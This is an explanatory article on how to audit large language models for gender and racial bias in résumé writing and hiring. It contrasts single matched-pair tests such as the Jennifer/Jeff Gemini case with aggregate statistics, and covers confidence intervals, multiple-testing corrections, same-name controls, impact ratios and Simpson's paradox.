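# Judging an AI model's bias from single cases and from averages

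## Single cases, averages and the claims each can support

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write résumés for applicants and screen them for employers. A bias audit checks whether a model's output changes with a personal trait, such as gender or race. Some auditors examine how the model responds to a single case when only that trait changes. Others run thousands of inputs and compare how the model treats each group on average. The two methods can give different answers about the same model, and they support different conclusions.

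In one widely shared case from June 2026, Jen Horsburgh asked Gemini to clean up her résumé and then ran it again under a man's name, Jeff. According to *Does AI Give Male Lawyers Better Resumes?* (2026), an article on the legal news site Above the Law, Gemini described the volunteer work as "community service" for Jennifer and "leadership" for Jeff. It wrote that Jennifer had "assisted with" and "collaborated on" projects that Jeff had "engineered" and "architected".

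The site's writer then repeated the test with a lawyer. He drew on eight real biographies of associates at large New York firms, four men and four women, to invent one fifth-year mergers associate. He gave Gemini the identical record in two fresh chats, once for "Vivian" and once for "Thomas", so that the first draft could not influence the second. Horsburgh's contrast in verbs did not recur, as both lawyers "represented" and "advised" their clients. But Thomas got an opening summary calling him "high-performing" and a description of his law school note. His moot court semifinal appeared under honours, while Vivian's appeared under activities, and Gemini left out her pro bono work. A $700 million programme of acquisitions became $700 in her version, which the writer attributed to ordinary error. Other differences favoured Vivian. Gemini called her the "primary author" of an agreement, the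 "lead" campus interviewer and the "primary liaison" with British lawyers, and only her version said she had "managed a team of 12".

Both tests show that two documents differed. For Horsburgh that may be what matters most, since she might have sent the weaker one to an employer. But neither test, as the article describes them, shows that the name caused the difference. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so repeating a request under the same name will usually produce a different résumé, and no request was repeated for Jennifer or Vivian to show how much the results vary. Horsburgh's result also reached the public because it was striking, and people who get two similar résumés seldom post about it. Above the Law published a mixed result, which makes this selection less of a concern, but its rerun does not refute hers because it used a different career, in a profession whose biographies,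 as the writer points out, nearly all follow the same formulas.

### What "bias" means

Such cases are hard to interpret partly because "bias" has two senses. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in a model's decision caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. It separates this from the normative sense, which is unfairness or discrimination. In a simulated hiring task, one model accepted 4 percentage points more applicants when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. In a loan task, another model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical ones. Both are biases in the descriptive sense, but Spanish may be a good reason to interview someone for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, while it is hard to think of a loan for which religion would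 be relevant.

From here on, bias means a systematic shift in a model's output caused by, or associated with, an attribute. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate judgement. Because the shift must be systematic, a difference in results for one pair of résumés does not meet this definition, however bad it looks.

### Matched pairs and correspondence audits

The usual way to isolate an attribute is the matched pair: two inputs that are identical except for that attribute. Vivian and Thomas were a matched pair. A correspondence audit does the same thing on a large scale, by submitting matched fictitious applications and comparing how the recipients treat them. Researchers in Britain ran such tests as early as 1970, but the model that most later work follows is the 2004 experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*

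Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job sites, altered them so they no longer matched a real person, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. They used Massachusetts birth records to find first names that were distinctively White or Black, and dropped names that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. They then answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each, and randomly chose one résumé in each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. Of the 4,870 résumés sent, those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points.

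We can read that number causally because of the lottery. Suppose instead that a researcher compares the outcomes of real applicants and finds that employers call back fewer Black candidates. As Bertrand and Mullainathan explain, employers see far more about an applicant than any survey records, so the gap might come from something the researcher never observed. The same problem arises with software, for example with a model that shortlists everyone with five years' experience and ignores everything else. If 60% of the male applicants and 50% of the female applicants have five years' experience, the shortlisting rates differ by 10 percentage points, although changing the name on any single application would change nothing. The gap in real outcomes may still matter a great deal, legally and otherwise, but it doesn't show whether changing the name would change the decision, which is what a matched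 pair tests.

Auditors can match applicants more closely when testing language models than economists could when testing employers. A personnel manager would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the 2004 study sent four different ones. A model in a fresh session has no memory of the last applicant, so auditors can show it the same qualifications twice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a correspondence audit from 2026, pairs a Black and a White candidate with the same education, work history, age and gender, and has models assess both for the same real job posting. It uses 24,024 pairs drawn from 6,006 postings.

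Audits of people and of models share a limit, because both change a name, and a name suggests more than race or gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that the names they used might also signal social class, but found little sign of this when they compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a large audit of five recent models, concede that their design cannot separate race from the social standing a name implies. Strictly, these studies measure the effect of a name, and attributing that effect to race or gender is the reader's inference.

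### The case effect and the aggregate effect

A little notation keeps the single case and the average apart. Let x stand for one complete input: the résumé, the job and the instructions to the model. Let Y be the outcome of interest, which could be a score, a yes-or-no decision or a count of forceful verbs. Because the output varies from run to run, the quantity to compare is the expected value of Y, meaning its average over a very large number of runs. The case effect is

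t(x) = E[Y given x with attribute A] − E[Y given x with attribute B]

where A and B might be the names Jeff and Jennifer. If a model shortlisted one résumé in 70 of 100 runs as Jeff and in 64 of 100 as Jennifer, the estimate of t(x) for that résumé would be 6 percentage points. A single run under each name also gives an estimate of t(x), but one so noisy that it is close to worthless.

The aggregate effect is the average of t(x) over a stated population of inputs. An average over sales and clerical jobs in two cities in 2001 and 2002 is a different quantity from an average over all jobs, so an average reported without its population has no clear meaning.

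The third quantity is the spread of t(x), its standard deviation across the population, which measures how much cases differ from one another. If t(x) is zero in each of two jobs, its average and spread are both zero. If it is +10 points in one job and −10 in the other, the average is still zero, but the spread is 10 points and every applicant faces a bias. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a résumé study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found a similar pattern, with an average screening gap near zero but gaps in particular occupations.

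Auditors can easily overestimate the spread of t(x), because in each case they observe t(x) plus the noise of the run. The 2004 experiment has the same difficulty. Counted by advertisement, 88% of employers treated the two groups equally (mostly by calling nobody), 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. The 3.5% can't be read as the share of employers who prefer Black applicants, because each employer answered only once, about résumés that differed in more than the name, and some of those callbacks would have gone the other way on another day. The study measured the average well but couldn't establish any particular employer's preference.

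### Four claims of rising generality

After a test like Horsburgh's, people make claims of very different reach, often in the same breath.

The most modest claim is that *this output differed*. The two documents are enough to prove it if the inputs were identical apart from the name and someone kept the full text of both documents.

The claim that *the model treats this input differently* means that t(x) is not zero for this résumé, and testing it requires repeated runs. An auditor would run the résumé many times as Jennifer and many times as Jeff, score the drafts by a rule fixed beforehand, and check how much drafts under the same name differ. The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the output is. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) included this same-name check in a study of nearly a million résumé summaries by generating every summary twice under each name.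 In all four models tested, two summaries shared slightly fewer words when the name changed than when only the random seed did, so names had a small effect beyond chance.

A claim that *the task shows an average gap* is about the aggregate effect. Supporting it requires a stated population of inputs, a sample that represents it, and enough matched pairs to measure the average with useful precision. Nghiem and colleagues came closer than most to running Horsburgh's test on a large scale, and they found almost no average difference. Across eight combinations of race and gender, the mean positivity of the summaries differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The variation was in the extremes, where a few summaries changed noticeably with the name, but no group consistently did worse. They call this pattern "symmetric instability", as opposed to "directional bias". In the notation above,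 the average of t(x) is near zero but its spread is not. Vivian and Thomas would fit this pattern, though one draft each can't confirm it. The study doesn't settle Horsburgh's case either, because it tested four older models, none of them Gemini, and asked for a short summary instead of a rewritten résumé. Each summary had three factual sentences drawn from the applicant's record and a fourth evaluating how that experience fitted the job, which leaves less room for a word like "architected" than a full résumé does.

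No single test supports the broadest claim, that *the model is biased*. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, compare two published findings on gender and occupation. In one, language models consistently paired male names with jobs such as surgeon and female names with jobs such as nurse. In the other, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. An auditor who ran only the first of these probes (small tests, each built to reveal one suspected behaviour) would have reached the opposite verdict from one who ran only the second. Morehouse and colleagues say that testing every use of a general-purpose model is impossible, so the claim needs results from several tasks and an explanation of why they should apply to the model's other uses. Vohra and Ravikiran are stricter: "An audit certifies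 the interface and wording it tests." On that view, most published verdicts on "the model" are about its behaviour on one task, and it would be better if they said which task.

### Confidence intervals and many tests at once

An average computed from a sample is an estimate of the true value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For large samples, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. In the 2004 experiment, treating the callbacks as independent gives a standard error of about 0.78 points for the 3.20-point gap, and an interval from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the gap is called "statistically significant at the 5% level."

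Smaller samples give wider intervals, which people often misread. Among women's résumés sent to sales jobs, Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 1.54 points, which was not significant. The same calculation gives an interval from about −1.7 to 4.8 points, which includes both zero and the 3.20-point gap found in the whole study. About a thousand résumés were too few to distinguish between no gap and a gap of that size, so it would be wrong to report that sales employers showed no bias.

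A 5% threshold also means that, where no effect exists, one test in twenty will raise a false alarm. This becomes a serious problem when an audit makes many comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36, with four group comparisons in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage), asking the models the question in three ways. If names had no influence anywhere, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%.

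A multiple-testing correction tightens the threshold to allow for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.14%. Arcuschin and colleagues use it in their search for unsuspected biases, where the number of candidates is large. Vohra and Ravikiran chose the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. None of their 36 comparisons remained significant after correction. In one of them, on hiring, models rated applicants with Black-sounding names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That result would be significant on its own, because its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if names had no effect, is about 4%. Among 36 tests, such a result is unremarkable. A stricter threshold also misses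 more small effects that are real, so the two researchers describe the advantage as below the threshold rather than as zero.

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who compares two résumés, except that the number of tests is unknown. Above the Law lists nine differences between its two drafts, five that disadvantage Vivian and four that favour her, but the writer chose them after reading the drafts. Two documents of that length differ in dozens of ways, and some of those differences will look gendered by chance. Horsburgh's post had already identified two differences to look for. The contrast in verbs did not recur, but the unpaid work did fare worse under the woman's name, this time because Gemini left it out. Only more runs could show whether Gemini would do so again.

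## Testing one case with a matched pair

To learn whether a model treats the same résumé differently under two names, an auditor repeats the request many times under each name and compares the results. At almost every step, something other than the name can produce a difference that looks like bias.

### Running the test

The auditor first chooses the input. A borderline case may be less typical, but it reveals more than a résumé so strong that the model would shortlist it under any name. The change must also make sense for the case. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how urgently five models rated emergency patients when the patient's gender changed, and excluded 22 of its 9,368 cases from the comparison because the complaint was linked to one sex. If a striking result prompted the test, as Horsburgh's might, the auditor should exclude that result and count only new ones.

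The auditor then changes one attribute and keeps everything else fixed, including the instructions, because even a small additional difference could explain the result. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot on a clinical agent (a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient) and saw two results that looked like demographic bias. They later found that the model had declined one request in the reference version and that the reissued prompt contained extra wording, so they could no longer attribute either result to the description of the patient.

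Each run takes place in a fresh session. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise mixing the versions in random order and recording the time of each run. Companies can update a hosted model without notice, and an update between the last "Jeff" run and the first "Jennifer" run would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the name.

Whoever scores the outputs should not be able to see the attribute. Scoring a rewritten résumé takes judgement, unlike recording a yes-or-no decision. To hide the attribute, Nghiem and colleagues told the models to refer to every applicant neutrally, for example as "they". The first name was absent from 99.6% of the summaries, and none contained a gendered pronoun. For a full résumé, the auditor can replace the name and pronouns with placeholders before scoring. Hiding the attribute matters just as much when another language model does the scoring, since that model may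 also react to the name.

Finally, the auditor compares the two versions. For a decision, the auditor subtracts one selection rate from the other to estimate t(x), the case effect. For free text, which may have no obvious score, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes another method. The auditor converts every output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how much outputs from the unchanged prompt vary, and checks whether outputs from the changed prompt differ by more than that. The method yields an effect size and a p-value. It can show that two sets of résumés differ, but not that one set is worse for the applicant, so someone still has to read them.

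### The same-name control

Runs with the same name can also differ, and an auditor can't interpret a difference between two names without knowing by how much. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this by giving their main model 16 fictional patients ten times each, with nothing changed, and comparing every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The decision differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution over controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its maker predicted it. The disagreement was also concentrated in a few combinations of patient and decision, with all ten runs agreeing in 75 of the 96. The auditor therefore has to measure the noise on the case being tested, because a rate from another model or case is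 a poor guide.

The four-patient pilot shows why this control is needed. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but simply repeating the original description changed 5.

Counting changed decisions is a weak test in any case. Suppose a model shortlists a résumé with probability p under one name and q under the other. With one run under each, the chance that the two decisions differ is

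p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The term in square brackets is the sum of the two same-name disagreement rates, so the first part of the right-hand side is their average. The effect of the name adds only its square. If p is 60% and q is 50%, the same-name rates are 48% and 50%, which average 49%, and the 10-point effect adds only 1 point, for a total of 50%. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a disagreement rate no higher than the control's is not evidence of fairness. The auditor should instead compare the two selection rates, which differ by 10 points.

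### What temperature 0 can and cannot do

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely word, which removes most of the sampling noise. Three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer made the same decisions every time at this setting. A model hosted by an outside company still made different decisions on repeated runs in 22 of 960 comparisons. Companies process many customers' requests together, and the mix can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic enough to change the most likely word.

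Testing at temperature 0 gives consistent answers, but they can misrepresent how much a name matters. If changing the name moves the probability of shortlisting from 49% to 51%, a trivial shift, the model can always reject the candidate under one name and always shortlist them under the other. If the name moves the probability from 55% to 90%, the output may not change at all. When an employer's system samples its answers, the audit needs to sample them too.

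Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, give an example of a difference that a model's most likely answer hides. They asked T5, a small model of the time, why an aspiring doctor had failed a hospital interview. For both "she" and "he", its most likely answer was that the applicant "was too nervous". When they used a method that favours answers more likely with one pronoun than the other, T5 answered that the woman had worn the wrong outfit and that the man lacked the required skills and experience.

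Running the model at temperature 0 also tests only one wording, and a harmless rewording might change the answer as easily as the name did. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Before attributing a change to the name, an auditor should therefore try neutral edits of similar length. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses 20 random word substitutions per case for this purpose. Real effects can still show up against such controls, as when Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in models' guesses of people's occupations from their biographies. The auditor should also check the direction of the changes, because similar rates can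 hide a small effect that always points the same way.

### How many runs a case needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two selection rates p and q, the number of runs needed under each name is approximately

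n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a 60% rate from a 50% rate, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per name and 770 in all. A gap of 20 points, 70% against 50%, needs only about 90 runs per name, while a gap of 5 points needs more than 1,500.

Smaller tests usually miss such gaps. With 100 runs per name, the chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 50% is about 30%, and with ten runs it is about 7%. For the résumé shortlisted in 70 of 100 runs as Jeff and 64 as Jennifer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −7 to 19 percentage points.

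One run per name can establish almost nothing. If the model's true shortlisting rates are 60% for one name and 50% for the other, the two decisions will agree half the time, differ in the direction of the bias 30% of the time, and differ in the opposite direction 20% of the time. If the name had no influence and the model shortlisted this résumé in half of all runs, the decisions would also differ half the time. Two different decisions therefore don't help the auditor tell whether the name had an influence.

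Some interfaces report the probability of each possible answer, so the auditor can read the chance of a "yes" directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of runs. Yang and colleagues found measures built on these probabilities far more sensitive than counts of changed answers, because they detect shifts that leave the answer unchanged, such as a fall from 95% to 85%. The probabilities are less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, since they then depend on the reasoning the model produced in that run.

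### What else changes with the name

An effect of the name is still a response to what *AgentFairBench* (2026) calls "the whole bundle a name carries", no matter how many times the auditor runs the test.

Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published people's ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names, and of 26 other social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. Those characteristics varied widely even among names that people associate with the same race and gender. An auditor can use the ratings to choose names that clearly signal the intended group and match on other traits. Vohra and Ravikiran, who took 40 names from this database, point out that names also differ in how foreign they sound to people.

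Social class is the most disputed of these associations. Some economists have argued from birth records that distinctive names signal race and little else, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's check on mothers' education also relied on such records. Crabtree and colleagues object that people often misperceive economic reality, so their beliefs about a name may not match the records. The objection is a good one, because an employer reacts to what a name suggests and not to birth records. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) found in five surveys that names commonly used to signal race did shift perceptions of class. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans judged people with Hispanic names about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens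 than people with White names, and assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. But both papers measured human perceptions, and a model may have different associations.

A new name can also clash with the rest of the document. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age and that people more often perceive older-sounding names as white. An old-fashioned name on a recent graduate's résumé may therefore look odd for reasons unrelated to race. Changing only the first name on a medical record that also states the patient's gender can put a woman's name on a male patient. In lending, postcode and occupation correlate with race and gender, so changing only one attribute can create an applicant who would rarely exist. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) instead matches each applicant with a real person from the other group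 whose finances are similar. These pairs are believable, but the two people differ in other ways, and the paper makes no causal claim for the comparison.

An auditor who uses only one name per group cannot separate a reaction to "Greg" from a reaction to White men in general, so Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each group in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* More names will not help if all of a group's names suggest a lower social class. An auditor has to rule out such associations to claim that an applicant lost an interview because of her race, but not to claim that she lost it because of her name.

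### Names, pronouns, dialect and explicit statements

Pronouns signal gender with fewer other associations than a name, but they do not indicate race and seldom appear in a résumé. An explicit statement, such as "the patient is a Black woman", is the clearest signal. But developers train models to respond carefully to protected attributes, so an explicit label may prompt more guarded behaviour than a name would. Young and Matthews tested this in their pain study by giving four models the same cases with explicit labels and with names alone. They found no difference between groups that remained significant after correction with either signal, although they could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in decisions about strong opioids.

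Dialect changes the request more than other signals do, because the auditor has to rewrite it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares dialect with names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two signals of race gave gaps in opposite directions. One reason is that models do not detect every signal equally well. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases from an explicit statement, in 9.7% from dialect, and in 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list. A model can also respond to a signal without identifying the group. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced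 larger disparities in its advice than in the advice of either of the other two models.

Signals can also work in combination. When Young and Matthews changed both the name and the stated gender of emergency patients, the woman got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man did with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.34 times as often with Gemini-3-Flash. When they changed only the stated gender, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57, but Gemini's fell to 1.00, so an auditor who had used only that test would have found no gender bias in Gemini. The most useful signal is generally the one that real inputs contain, which is a name in a résumé and may well be dialect in a chatbot conversation.

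### When one case is enough

With enough runs and the right controls, a gap between the two versions shows that the behaviour exists and that the change caused it in this input. It doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, how large it is on average or which direction it takes in other inputs. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had GPT-4o score fictional Mexican CVs twice, switching the first name and stated gender. Women applying to drive trucks scored higher when presented as men, while men applying to be nurses scored higher when presented as women. The model also favoured women for chief financial officer, which, like truck driving, is a job that men dominate. Someone who had tested only the chief financial officer job might have wrongly concluded that the model favours women in male-dominated work.

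When even one biased case is unacceptable, finding one is enough to establish a problem, and waiting for an average only prolongs the harm. Suppose a lender promises that an applicant's religion will never affect a decision. If, over enough runs, its model approves the same application 60% of the time with one religion stated and 50% with another, the lender has broken that promise, even if the model treats every other application fairly.

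The usual reply is that severity and frequency are different questions. A lender may know that such a decision is intolerable without knowing how many applicants it has affected, whether another model would do better, or whether a repair that fixes this application has fixed the rest. "Never" is also a harder standard to meet than it sounds. Almost any edit shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so with enough runs nearly every matched pair would show some difference, and the lender has to decide how small a gap to ignore. This doesn't mean the lender kept its promise, and one confirmed case may be reason enough to suspend the system. But the lender needs evidence about frequency to choose a replacement, because a model that handles this application perfectly could treat many more people unfairly on others.

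## How an average can hide bias in particular jobs

An employer that wants to know how many people its model has disadvantaged will usually start with selection rates, such as the shares of men and women the model shortlisted last year, because it already has them. These rates can't isolate the effect of a name, as matched pairs can, but they show who was shortlisted. The results depend heavily on which applications the auditor combines.

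### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the model selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a model selects 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sets the threshold for concern at 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule.

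When few people apply, luck alone can push a ratio below 0.8. In applying the EEOC standard to hiring software, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a low ratio as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. They use a two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The result is the size of the gap in standard errors, and a value of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level.

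Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer to drive trucks, and the employer's model selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67. Since p is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.02), or 0.0707, and z is 0.20/0.0707, or 2.83. The model's selections for this job have an adverse impact on women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply to the same employer as nurses, and the model selects 40 of the men and 60 of the women. The ratio is again 0.67 and z is again 2.83, but the adverse impact is on men. If the auditor merges the two jobs, the model has selected 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the impact ratio is 1 and z is zero.

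The merged figures correctly show that the employer selects men and women at equal rates overall. But people apply for particular jobs, and a woman who applies to drive a truck is one-third less likely to be selected than a man who does.

A merged rate can also mislead when men and women apply for different jobs in different proportions. Suppose a shop's model selects 80% of men and 60% of women for cashier jobs, and 30% of men and 20% of women for manager jobs. Of 1,000 men, 200 apply as cashiers and 800 as managers, so the model selects 160 + 240 = 400. Of 1,000 women, 500 apply for each job, so it selects 300 + 100 = 400. Women do worse in both jobs, but the merged ratio is again 1 because more of them apply for the job that is easier to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it can also produce a merged gap when no single job has one. A matched-pair audit avoids this problem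 because every résumé appears equally often under each name in each job, so its merged rate can mislead only when jobs have opposite gaps.

### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

Bommasani and colleagues had a rare chance to compare merged and separate rates in real hiring. The company pymetrics screened applicants for large employers using online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and appetite for risk. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in its own database. The model then recommended some new applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. These were not language models, and their inputs included no names or résumés, but selection rates work the same way for any screening software.

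The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data-sharing agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research. Its own researchers had earlier published an analysis of all applications together that found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the applications. They then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit false alarms.

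| Group | Merged selection rate | Merged impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Of the 772 positions tested for adverse impact on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) showed it after correction. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all their applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The average gap in those positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the merged data. The larger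 figure is probably a little too high, because a position is more likely to fail the test when chance has widened its gap. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 115,317 applications, or 14.74% of their total, and equal rates would have added 29,320 recommendations.

Dividing the data by occupation did not reveal most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In management jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold, yet about 15% of the individual positions showed adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with ratios below 0.8. Its ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but these were based on only eight and ten positions, respectively.

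Such a test requires knowing applicants' race, but about 60% of applicants have none on record, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect it. Following EEOC guidance, Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and for Black applicants they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact because they couldn't count applicants with no recorded race or positions they didn't test. That seems right for the total but is less certain for the size of the gaps, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could bias the measured rates in either direction.

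The results also don't show why the gaps arose. The gaps are more striking because pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. The people who applied for some jobs may have differed from the people on whom the company had checked its models, but the researchers did not test this. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether the models turned away good candidates or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

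Even a separate rate for each position is an average over people, so it doesn't show whether the same people are rejected each time. Among applicants who tried for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would be rejected for all four if the decisions were independent. A fuller comparison that used each position's own rejection rate also showed more complete rejections than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers' reliance on one vendor. In support, they cite an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and complete rejections were about as common as they would be if decisions were independent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers made their résumés about equally appealing. Real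 applicants vary, and someone who performs poorly at the games would probably do badly with several vendors.

### Opposite gaps in men's and women's occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, and then had models score the résumés and suggest salaries. The six were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from the United States, DeepSeek 3.2 from China, and Mistral Large 3 from France. The study assigned gender at random, so differences between applicants can't explain the gaps it found.

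Women and men received almost the same average score across all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80% (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab).

A gap in scores as small as 2.7% can matter when a screening system uses the scores to make decisions. In a simulation of the first stage of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. A small change in score can decide the outcome for anyone close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, lowering a group's scores by an eighth of a standard deviation moves about 5% of the group from above the cut-off to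 below it.

The gaps had two sources. Models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Models also wrote different résumés for women and men. Women's résumés put more weight on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell 81% of the time whether a résumé had been written for a man or a woman. Horsburgh noticed a difference at this writing stage. An auditor who tests only the scoring, with identical résumés, would miss any disadvantage created by the writing.

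The differences in suggested salaries did not cancel out in the same way. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially wide pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. The average was reassuring for scores but worrying for pay, so an auditor who had chosen to measure only one of them would have given a misleading account of the models. Averaging over models can also hide opposite results. When the prompt conveyed gender through names instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

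Telling the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of outside experts' reactions to the study. A smaller uniform correction would also fail, because adding 2.7% to every woman's score would close the gap in male-dominated occupations but double women's advantage in female-dominated ones. Giving the models more detail about the applicant's education and experience made the résumés they wrote more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring.

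One of those experts, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, argues that the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies of gender bias contradicted one another. Such gaps could make even audits of the same model disagree. Suppose a model scores women 2.7% lower in male-dominated jobs and 2.7% higher in female-dominated ones. An audit that samples both kinds equally will find no gap. If seven in ten of its jobs are male-dominated, it will find a gap of about 1.1% against women, and if seven in ten are female-dominated, a gap of about 1.1% in their favour.

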